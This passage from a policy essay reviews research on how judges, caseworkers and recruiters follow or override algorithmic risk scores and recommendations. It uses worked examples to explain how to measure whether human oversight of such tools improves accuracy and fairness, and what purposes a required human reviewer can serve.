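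Some decisions to override or follow advice have more to do with blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the newspapers may report it, but a judge who needlessly detains someone will probably hear no more about it. Albright argues that a recommendation to be lenient shifts part of the blame for a bad outcome from the judge to whoever wrote the recommendation. This can be tested in Kentucky, where judges already had access to risk levels before June 2011. If advice only informs judges about risk, adding a recommendation to the same risk level should not change their decisions.

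The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who didn't have to put up money rose by half. Part of that increase came from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the new law required them to consider them. In a later version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) allows for this and attributes a rise of 30 to 40% to the recommendation itself, for cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though judges can hardly have learned anything new about them from a "low risk" label.

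This is good evidence that a recommendation influences decisions beyond the information it provides, though blame is only one possible explanation. Two other findings suggest the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct hardly changed. In Virginia, a separate score for sex offenders could only recommend raising the upper limit on sentences, yet sentences fell overall after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac think low scores may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient. Rule-makers who want reviewers to exercise judgment should therefore consider who will be blamed when they do.

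### The same advice for different people

In Kentucky, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were about equally likely to avoid money bail before the recommendation was introduced. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid it. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Overall, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail. The gap would have been 3.3 points if judges had followed the advice in every case, so differences in scores explain only part of it.

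Albright's analysis suggests that most of the racial gap in Kentucky judges' responses to algorithmic advice arose because judges in counties with many Black defendants followed the advice less, whatever the defendant's race. When she allowed each judge to have a different response to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by 75%. Stevenson, describing a 2019 study in The Intercept (2020), gave a different explanation: Kentucky judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. If Albright is right, a disciplinary body looking for prejudiced judges could find few, even though Black defendants across the state got less benefit from the advice. The 2025 version of her paper drops the section on race, so her finding is provisional.

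Selective adherence by individuals is easier to isolate in an experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three with Dutch participants. In the first two, participants followed an algorithm's prediction about as readily as a human expert's. The second also varied whether the prediction matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed. Participants followed it more readily when it did, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had contributed to discrimination in childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest the scandal had made civil servants more cautious.

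That explanation is plausible but untested. It's also possible that trained officials are less prone to selective adherence than the public, though evidence from Virginia gives some reason to doubt this. In the courts that responded most to the score, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

Reviewers can also add to discrimination by applying biased advice equally to everyone. In the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants followed advice from a discriminatory system as readily as advice from one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less biased choices, but participants' own biases still affected the result. In later interviews, they spoke of putting their company's interests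 ahead of fairness. These findings are a problem for a rule that relies on recruiters to notice bias, because a recruiter who sees one candidate's recommendation at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern that appears only across many decisions.

Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, got a similar result when they asked people to act as recruiters and choose among equally qualified candidates of different races. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates from each group at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured one group, so did the participants, whichever group it was. An employer that had screened its recruiters for prejudice would still have had this problem, because the participants showed no racial preference when deciding alone. However, they were not deciding real applications, and professional recruiters with a vacancy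 to fill might read the CVs more carefully.

### How a score changes the weight people give to risk

Green and Chen asked whether seeing a risk score changes what people are trying to achieve when they make a decision. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), lay participants decided simulated cases about pretrial release and government loans, with or without a risk score. They also estimated the risk in each case, which let the researchers separate changes in how risky participants thought someone was from changes in how much risk they would accept.

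Suppose an official working without a score refuses loans to applicants when she puts their chance of default above 30%. She estimates one applicant's chance at 35% and refuses him. When she sees a score, she correctly lowers her estimate to 25%, so he would get the loan under her old limit. But a screen that shows only the risk of default may also make her worry more about default. If her limit then falls to 20%, she refuses him again, even though her prediction has improved.

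Green and Chen found such shifts in both settings. In the loan cases, the score made participants more averse to risk, and they approved less aid. In the bail cases, it made them respond more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention. These changes counteracted the benefit of better predictions. In their earlier experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), participants using the same kind of score raised their risk predictions more often for Black defendants and lowered them more often for white ones.

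Lay people deciding hypothetical cases have no settled idea of how much risk a court or lender should accept, so a risk score may sway them more than it would sway a judge. But a new caseworker may have no settled idea either. Reviewing her overrides would not reveal this, since she could follow every score and still apply a stricter standard than the legislature intended. The legislature would have to specify which factors count besides risk, such as the applicant's need for the loan, and how much weight to give them.

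### When screeners caught the errors

The best evidence that discretion helps comes from child welfare. For a time after Allegheny County launched its screening tool, a technical fault caused some data to be entered incorrectly, so call-screening staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

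The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. The errors were unplanned and the families were real, so the usual doubts about laboratory tasks don't apply. Walter cites the study as a reason to improve human oversight rather than abandon it. The study doesn't show that the screeners caught every error, or that they would do as well with other kinds of errors.

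Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, looked at four years of decisions in the same county. Staff chose to investigate Black and white children's cases at more similar rates than the tool would have alone. In interviews, the workers said they weighed the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. The effect on accuracy was less clear. The study compared staff decisions with those the tool would have made alone, an arrangement the county had never proposed, so it doesn't show whether families were better off than before the tool was introduced.

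Grimon and Mills answered that question more directly with a field trial, *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (2022). They randomly varied whether the workers deciding which reports to investigate could see a risk score. Children whose cases were decided with the score later had fewer hospital visits for injuries, and racial disparities narrowed. The workers' notes indicate that having the score let them concentrate on other features of the report, and the improvements did not come from simply following it. The trial is about as close as research has come to showing that people can make better important decisions with advice than without it.

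### What the screeners had and the judges lacked

A screener in Allegheny County has heard or read what the caller said about the child. The tool's score comes from administrative records and doesn't take that allegation into account, so she can notice when a low score seems at odds with a detailed report of a recent injury. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had much less information. They generally decided before the hearing, from a written report, without having spoken to the defendant or the lawyers. The hearing, held by video link from the jail, usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions.

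Information that a tool doesn't use can be very useful to a judge when it bears on the outcome. The Intercept reports that Kentucky's tool treated people without a permanent address as high risk. Shameka Parrish-Wright, who ran the state's branch of the Bail Project, said her homeless clients came back to court with the organisation's help. Knowing that a defendant had this help would give a judge a good reason to override the score. Homelessness alone would not be a good reason, since the tool had already counted it.

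More information alone would not have been enough, though. The best judges in the city worked from the same kind of report as the worst, and it included the defendant's race and other details that the tool left out. The best judges picked out the useful details. They were also more likely than their colleagues to set conditions such as drug treatment instead of money bail. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which outside facts to consider, such as a defendant's finances when setting bail, but they did not test such training.

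The two groups also faced different tests. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether people could tell when faulty data had made a tool go wrong, while Angelova and colleagues tested whether people could predict better than a tool that was working properly. Someone may well be able to do the first and not the second, so the studies conflict less than they seem to. A rule could require reviewers to catch faulty scores using facts the tool never had, which screeners have done in practice. It could also require them to improve on sound predictions through general good judgment, which about nine in ten of the city's judges failed to do.

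## How to measure whether people rely on advice well

Managers and lawyers most often ask for the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the algorithm's advice. This rate does not show whether people rely on the advice well. Reviewers may agree because the advice is right or because they have stopped checking, and they may disagree because they catch mistakes or because they ignore good advice. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, the number of overrides did not distinguish the better judges from the worse ones.

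To tell these apart, an agency needs to know which advice was right. For some measures, it also needs to know what the reviewer would have decided without the advice.

### A worked example

Suppose a benefits agency has an algorithm that gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 claims and gets 850 right. Its reviewers first decide every claim without the advice and get 750 right, 650 where the algorithm is right and 100 where it is wrong. The agency then shows them the advice and lets them change their answers. They keep every answer that already agrees with the algorithm.

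| First answers | Cases | Final decision follows the advice | Final decision departs from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 650 | 650 (right) | 0 |
| Only the algorithm right | 200 | 140 (right) | 60 (wrong) |
| Only the reviewer right | 100 | 60 (wrong) | 40 (right) |
| Both wrong | 50 | 50 (wrong) | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

The usual measures are all ratios of numbers in this table.

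| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| Override rate | Overrides ÷ all decisions | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| Share of overrides that are right | Overrides of wrong advice ÷ all overrides | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
| Share of wrong advice followed | Wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations | 110 ÷ 150 = 73% |
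| Combined accuracy | Right final decisions ÷ all decisions | 830 ÷ 1,000 = 83% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the algorithm was right at first | 140 ÷ 200 = 0.70 |
| Relative self-reliance | Times the reviewer held firm against wrong advice ÷ cases where only the reviewer was right at first | 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40 |

Whether 83% is a good result depends on the alternative. If the agency is deciding whether to buy the algorithm, the alternative is its reviewers working alone, who achieve 75%, so the advice prevents 80 errors. If it is deciding whether to keep the reviewers, the alternative is the algorithm working alone, which achieves 85%, so the reviewers add 20 errors overall. The EDPS defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. On accuracy alone,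 these reviewers fail that test. They might still pass it if their 40 corrections saved people from losing an income and most of their 60 new mistakes were small overpayments.

For this reason an agency should keep separate tables for advice to pay and advice to stop payment, and for each group it worries about. If reviewers held firm in 60% of cases for native-born claimants and 20% for foreign-born ones, and the two groups were equally common, the average would be 40% and a single table would look exactly like the one above.

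### Why agreement and override rates prove so little

Most of the 90% agreement did not come from reliance on the advice. The advice changed the reviewers' answers in only 200 of the 900 matching decisions. In 650, they had already reached the right answer by themselves, and in the other 50 they had already made the same mistake as the algorithm.

The agreement rate also says little about accuracy, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show for yes-or-no decisions. Their formulas reduce to a simple sum:

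combined accuracy = algorithm's accuracy + right overrides − wrong overrides

In the example, combined accuracy is 85% + 4% − 6% = 83%. With the same algorithm and the same 90% agreement, it could be anywhere from 75%, if all 100 overrides were of right advice, to 95%, if all were of wrong advice. Reviewers who chose 100 cases to override at random would override about 15 wrong recommendations and 85 right ones, for a combined accuracy of about 78%.

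A legislator who worries about rubber-stamping might require reviewers to override at least 10% of the advice. All of these offices would comply, including the one that picks its overrides at random. The quota would also give a reviewer who is short at the end of the month a reason to override a few files she hasn't read.

An override quota does more damage as the algorithm improves. Schoeffer and colleagues' results imply that reviewers can't beat the algorithm if they override it more than twice as often as it errs. An algorithm that is right in 95% of cases makes 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000. Reviewers who must override 100 will override at least 50 right ones, so they can at best match the algorithm, and only if they catch every mistake.

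The agreement rate can be evidence of bad review, but it is never evidence of good review, however high or low it is. If the rate is higher than the algorithm's accuracy, the difference is the minimum share of cases in which reviewers followed wrong advice. Here that minimum is 5%, or 50 cases, though the true number is 110. Reviewers who always agree with a fallible tool correct none of its errors. *Believing or doubting*, from the research lab of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, describes a case in which a court could, for this reason, treat constant agreement with a credit score as a sign that review was not meaningful.

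### Recording what people thought first

An agency that knows which advice was right can calculate the first five measures from its decision log. The last two also require the reviewer's first answer. These two come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which excludes every case where the person and the algorithm agreed from the start, because such cases don't show whether the person relied on the algorithm or on their own judgment.

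The reviewers followed correct advice in 70% of the 200 cases where they needed it. Without the reviewers' first answers, an evaluator would find only that they followed correct advice in 790 of 850 cases, or 93%. That rate makes their judgment look better than it was, because it includes 650 cases they would have got right anyway.

An evaluator should report both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures, because a change that improves one can worsen the other. Suppose the agency redesigns its screen, and reviewers now switch to right advice in 160 of the 200 cases but reject wrong advice in only 20 of the 100. Combined accuracy is still 83%, so only the two measures together show that twenty people now get a right decision where they would previously have got a wrong one, and that the reverse is true for twenty others.

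*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people switched to correct advice more often when its explanation included examples than when it only listed the features behind the advice. But those who saw examples also resisted wrong advice less than people who saw no explanation, by between 1.0 and 24.6%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a single overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

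Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on about 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an algorithm. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the algorithm. They switched to right advice in 39% of the relevant cases, compared with 30% for the others, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Both groups resisted wrong advice in around 70% of the relevant cases. Average trust in the system hardly differed between the groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale, so a survey of trust would not have shown the change in behaviour.

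Recording a first answer makes reviewers decide everything twice. It can also change the behavior it is meant to measure because, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, people may cling to their first guess. Many real decisions also have no stage at which a person decides alone. An agency could collect first answers for only a sample of cases, or have reviewers judge the same files in separate sessions, as in the knee scan study. The gap between sessions keeps reviewers from clinging to their first guess, but they may still change their minds for reasons other than the advice. By Schemmer and colleagues' measures, the clinicians in that study scored 0.97 for switching to right advice and 0.76 for resisting wrong advice.

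Researchers disagree about what counts as relying on advice well. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if people with advice do better than both the people alone and the algorithm alone. The reviewers in the example would meet that standard if they held firm in more than 60 of the 100 cases instead of 40, or switched in more than 160 of the 200 instead of 140. Other researchers count how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, without comparing the results to how the people or the algorithm would have done alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures, 20 of which used novices, and found three competing views of appropriate reliance and no agreed way to measure it. When a vendor claims that a design "improves appropriate reliance", a regulator should ask for the formula and, preferably,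 the four rows of counts.

### The ability to spot errors and the readiness to object

Some people object to advice more readily than others without being better at recognising mistakes. Psychologists separate readiness to object from skill at recognising mistakes with signal detection theory, which they use for tasks such as deciding whether a faint sound was present. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check algorithms. Sensitivity is their ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is their readiness to report an error.

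The calculation uses two rates. In the example, the reviewers overrode 40 of the 150 wrong recommendations, for a hit rate of 26.7%, and 60 of the 850 correct ones, for a false-alarm rate of 7.1%. The standard method converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, written z, where 50% becomes 0 and lower rates become negative.

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = −0.62 − (−1.47) = 0.85

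response bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (−0.62 − 1.47) = 1.05

Someone who overrode at random would have a sensitivity of 0, so these reviewers have some ability to spot errors. Their positive response bias means they tend to let advice stand unless the evidence against it is fairly strong.

Now suppose their manager warns them about automation bias, and they start to override half of the wrong recommendations. If their sensitivity stays the same, the formula gives the number of right recommendations they will also override. The table compares this office with one that instead gives its reviewers better evidence, such as direct access to employers' payroll records, which raises their sensitivity to 2.

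| Reviewers | Sensitivity | Wrong advice overridden (of 150) | Right advice overridden (of 850) | Override rate | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 40 | 60 | 10% | 83% |
| After the warning | 0.85 | 75 | 168 | 24% | 76% |
| With better evidence | 2.00 | 78 | 22 | 10% | 91% |

After the warning, the reviewers catch nearly twice as many of the algorithm's errors, and an agency that tracked only caught errors would report a success. But the reviewers also reject so much good advice that they do barely better than without the algorithm. The reviewers with better evidence catch slightly more errors and override the algorithm no more often than before the warning.

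On the same assumptions, reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.85 could hardly beat this algorithm, however readily they objected. At best, they would override about 14 recommendations in 1,000, of which 8 would be wrong and 6 right, for a net gain of two cases. Such an agency has little to gain from changing its staff's attitude to the software. It would do better to give them new information or reconsider their role.

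The bell curves are a convenient assumption that real reviewers won't match exactly. But the two underlying rates don't depend on it, and an agency that reports both has already avoided the main mistake. Researchers have used the method on tasks close to office work. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Both what they learned before the task and the design of the information they saw during it affected how well they detected errors.

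### Relying too much and too little at once

The reviewers in the example do worse than the algorithm, which suggests they should follow it more. But 110 of their 170 errors come from following wrong advice and only 60 from overriding right advice, which suggests they should follow it less. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) find this contradiction in the research literature and blame the usual definition of appropriate reliance.

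That definition depends only on whether the advice turned out to be right. But a reviewer who has no other evidence makes a sensible choice by following advice that has a 95% chance of being right, even in the one case in 20 where it is wrong. The definition also treats all wrong choices alike. Choosing the algorithm's answer over one's own is a small misjudgment if the two were about equally likely to be right, but a serious one if the algorithm was very probably wrong.

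Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the algorithm. In the example, the reviewers go with the algorithm in 200 of the 300 disagreements, so the level is 67%. To judge whether this is too high, the researchers imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the file, the reviewer's first answer and the advice, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

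Suppose that in 100 of the 300 disagreements a document in the file contradicts the advice. The reviewer's first answer is right in 70 of those 100 cases and in 30 of the other 200. The ideal decision-maker would side with the reviewer in those 100 cases and with the algorithm in the other 200, getting 70 + 170 = 240 disagreements right. With the 650 cases where both were right from the start, her accuracy would be 89%, compared with 83% for the real reviewers.

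Guo and colleagues split this 6-point gap into two losses and divide each by the largest possible gain from combining the person with the algorithm. That gain is 4 points, because the ideal decision-maker achieves 89% and the better of the person and the algorithm achieves 85% alone.

reliance loss = (ideal accuracy − ideal accuracy at the reviewers' level of reliance) ÷ maximum gain = (89 − 89) ÷ 4 = 0

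discrimination loss = (ideal accuracy at the reviewers' level of reliance − reviewers' accuracy) ÷ maximum gain = (89 − 83) ÷ 4 = 1.5

The reliance loss is zero because the ideal decision-maker would also follow the algorithm in 200 of the 300 disagreements. The reviewers follow it exactly as often as they should, but in the wrong cases, and the resulting loss is one and a half times what the combination could have gained. Telling them to trust the software more, or to trust it less, would not help.

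Guo and colleagues recalculated the results of three published experiments in this way. In one, people answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. People with advice did better than either the AI or people alone, and the original researchers suspected that adding explanations didn't improve the result further because it made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues also found that people relied on it too much, but nearly all of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions, rather than from accepting it too often. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions. No screen design could have helped people improve much on that AI, so the experiment was a poor test of whether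 they can.

The method's weak point is that someone has to estimate how much the ideal decision-maker could have learned from the files. For their main figures, Guo and colleagues treat every outcome in the data as if the file had revealed it, which sets the standard too high. They reached the same conclusions with a lower estimate, which they got by grouping similar cases. But the estimate can change the diagnosis. If the documents in the example had hardly helped to settle the disagreements, the ideal decision-maker would have followed the algorithm in nearly all of them, and the same reviewers would have been relying on it too little.

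### When nobody knows the right answer

All the measures that count right decisions need a correct answer to compare them with. Sometimes researchers can estimate a missing answer, as they did for detained defendants. For other decisions, there may be no such answer. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a court's decision can be checked only through another legal procedure, so nothing outside the legal process can establish that it was correct.

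Fairness is similarly hard to score. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues in which the provider of a hiring system says that women's selection rate should be at least 80% of men's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the ratio is 75%. By the provider's standard, this output is unfair and the reviewer should catch it. But the employer may look at the candidates and judge the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law, which in the EU has relied less on such ratios. The ratio is also weak evidence of unfairness, because the rates would be equal if the system had picked one more woman. Someone has to choose the standard before anyone can count the reviewer's errors.

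An agency can still measure how strongly the advice influences decisions. It can calculate Guo and colleagues' level of reliance from only the first answer, the advice and the final decision. It can also run a test, with no real claimant affected, in which two groups of reviewers get the same file with opposite advice. If 70% refuse the claim when advised to refuse it and 40% refuse when advised to grant it, the advice accounts for 30 decisions in 100. A legislature that was told the human decides may want to know the size of this influence, though the test doesn't show that the influence is bad. Even advice with little authority can influence people. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which AI advice changed people's moral judgments although the advice was inconsistent, and other work suggesting that people examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

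Parts of a decision may have a right answer even when the whole does not. For example, anyone can check whether the risk score behind a two-year sentence counted someone else's conviction, even though nobody can prove that the sentence was correct. The Allegheny screeners were less likely to follow scores distorted by faulty data, and an agency can record how often its own reviewers notice such faults. For questions of judgment, it can ask experienced staff to decide a sample of files again without seeing the advice. If they often disagree with each other, their answers are a poor standard for anyone else, and the disagreement suggests that the rule they apply is unclear.

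Records of how people reached their decisions are useful even when no one knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that proving automation bias by re-running a decision process as an experiment would usually cost too much for a lawsuit. They think expert testimony is more practical, where the expert examines the conditions of review and the time stamps in the log. Reviewers who typically spend 40 seconds on files that take ten minutes to read are not reading them, but spending ten minutes doesn't prove that they are.

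## Deciding whether to require a human, and for what purpose

Whether 40 seconds is long enough for a reviewer to spend on a file depends on the purpose of the review. If legislators want her to catch wrong fraud flags, she needs longer. If they want claimants to speak to someone before losing their income, her time on the phone matters more than her time on the file. If the drafter doesn't specify the purpose, it is also unclear what powers the reviewer should have, what an evaluator should measure, and whether another safeguard would work better.

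### What a human could be for

Policymakers rarely state what they want the human to do, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). The paper lists nine roles for the human and divides the first, correction, into three kinds. The table applies these roles to a benefits office and gives a possible test of success for each.

| Role | What the human does | What would count as success |
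|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Overrides a fraud flag that the payslips contradict | Fewer or less harmful errors than the algorithm makes alone |
| Correcting for circumstances | Considers facts outside the data, such as a stay in hospital | Better decisions in unusual cases, without new errors in ordinary ones |
| Correcting bias | Notices that the software flags foreign-born claimants on weaker evidence | Smaller unjustified gaps between groups in the final decisions |
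| Resilience | Takes over when the software breaks down | Correct payments continue during the failure |
| Justification | Explains the decision | The claimant learns the real reasons and can use them to contest it |
| Dignity | Listens to the claimant | The claimant has a say, and the decision-maker considers it |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | The person who answers had the power, information and time to decide differently |
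| Standing in | Shows the public that someone has done something | A name appears on each decision, which protects nobody unless that person also fills another role |
| Friction | Slows the process down | The agency finds faults before they affect thousands of people |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | Staff stay employed, whether or not claimants benefit |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the software | Fewer incomplete or mistaken applications |

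The roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions needs to know how the software reached them but, in Crootof and colleagues' view, may not need the power to change them. Someone who only takes the blame needs no power.

One person can fill several roles, and people sometimes state a respectable purpose to hide another. A profession that wants to protect its jobs can easily argue that its members catch the software's mistakes. Protecting jobs may be a legitimate aim, but if mistakes are the real concern, the legislature could also require better software, which might eliminate some of those jobs. Crootof and colleagues suggest requiring whoever builds or uses a system to state what the human is for, with lighter supervision for those who make a good case and penalties for those who refuse.

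Michigan's fraud program shows what can go wrong when nobody asks how adding a human will serve the intended purpose. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Crootof and colleagues treat this as a way to correct errors, and they cite the lower error rate in cases that staff had handled. But those cases can't be fairly compared with the others. Most of the reversals among them came from averaging wages over a quarter, so ending that practice would have helped claimants more than having another person apply it.

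### Whether people make decisions more accurate

The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together, and provided 370 results.

The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result into a common unit called Hedges' g:

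g = (combination's average score − comparison's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If caseworkers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the combination is 2.3 points less accurate than the comparison. The full formula also includes a slight correction for small samples.

| Combination compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
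|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

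The last two rows matter most for a rule on oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same design for both and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI's advice. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's advice, which was worse than the AI alone. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

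This is discouraging for a rule that relies on staff to catch errors, because agencies usually buy software that they believe predicts better than their staff. But the results varied enormously, and a loss is not inevitable. The clinicians who read knee scans were less accurate than the AI when working alone but outperformed it when they had its help. A drafter should expect a loss when the algorithm is more accurate than the staff, unless a test of the actual task shows otherwise.

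The right comparison also depends on which alternatives are lawful. If a constitution forbids software from sentencing anyone, a legislature considering a risk score should compare judges who see it with judges who don't. The average gain from people using algorithms, compared with people alone, was fairly large, though Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals publish such gains more readily than failures. They also warn that a human who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents rare but very harmful errors.

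Comparing a combination with the better of two performers is also a strict test. In a small experiment, the higher scorer may have been partly lucky, which could make the combination's loss look somewhat larger than it is. This bias is unlikely to explain the contrast between the last two rows.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. They produced four results, which were positive on average but too few to show much. A benefits agency could try this by letting software check a claim's arithmetic while a caseworker judges whether the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, instead of requiring the caseworker to approve the software's answer to both questions.

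A later synthesis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, which produces text or images. It drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI's performance by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, although this comparison was exploratory and the result may reflect other differences between the experiments.

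AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some individual results may be wrong. The 2024 review is more relevant to a fraud score or a bail tool because it covered mostly older kinds of AI. Still, the two studies agree, which suggests that newer models have not removed the problem.

### When a human makes the algorithm more acceptable

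People may accept an algorithm more readily if someone can change its answer. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this with 292 students at ETH Zurich, as they describe in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well strangers had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers chose human estimates that were almost identical to the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

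When students had to accept the estimate as it stood, 66% chose the model over the human source. When they could adjust it, the share rose by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. The students were worst at correcting serious mistakes. They were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did, they tended to change it less.

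In this experiment, choosing the model did not improve accuracy, because the alternative was equally good. It could improve accuracy at an agency whose staff would otherwise decide unaided. Suppose that the software is right 85% of the time and staff are right 75% of the time, and that letting staff adjust the software's answers raises its use from 66% to 73% of cases. The extra use adds 0.7 percentage points to overall accuracy, so the agency benefits only if the adjustments lower accuracy by less than about one point in the cases where staff use the software.

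A drafter who wants public acceptance may gain more by regulating where the data come from than by requiring a human. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people considered decisions less legitimate as AI played a larger part in them. But it mattered much more whether the data had been gathered for that decision or compiled by a third party. If the public objects to a benefits agency buying shopping records, having a caseworker look at a score built from those records does little to address the objection.

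### Why rules on inputs can misfire

Rules against bias often concern the algorithm's inputs, for instance by banning information about race or birthplace. In *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*, a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Columbia law professor Talia Gillis warns that such a ban may fail to reduce disparities, and can increase them, when a biased human makes the final decision. With Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin, she built a mathematical model that compares automation, where the algorithm's output takes effect directly, with assistance, where it informs a person.

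For example, suppose foreign-born and native-born loan applicants with similar files both default 10% of the time, but a loan officer believes the foreign-born ones default twice as often. If the software uses birthplace and shows a 10% risk for an applicant from each group, she has evidence against her belief. If the law bans birthplace as an input, the software still shows 10% for both, but she knows it ignored birthplace, so she doubles the figure for the foreign-born applicant and refuses him. If the software decided alone, both applicants would get the loan with or without the ban.

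This result is theoretical and doesn't establish how often real officials behave this way. A prejudiced officer might distrust the first screen as well. A legislature may also have good reasons to keep birthplace out of the software, such as preventing it from penalising people for their group's record. The lesson for a drafter is to look at final decisions. Gillis notes that Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases, yet requires bias testing only of the automated system. She wants impact assessments to cover the whole decision, including what the human does with the output.

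### Whether the state owes people a human decision

Some people argue that individuals are owed a human decision even if it doesn't improve results. For example, a claimant might miss three appointments because her father was dying, while the software only counts missed appointments. Programmers could add a box for a dying parent, but the next claimant will have a reason that nobody thought of. Someone has to decide whether a reason is good enough, which is a moral judgment about this claimant and can't come from the records of people like her. On this view, the agency has wronged her if nobody considered her reason, even if the decision would have been the same.

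Green attributes to Reuben Binns the view that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a related argument about judges in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. According to a review in Jotwell, they argue that in a democracy, anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply. Software cannot meet this condition because, unlike a judge, it could never be a defendant. Both arguments would still apply if the software were more accurate.

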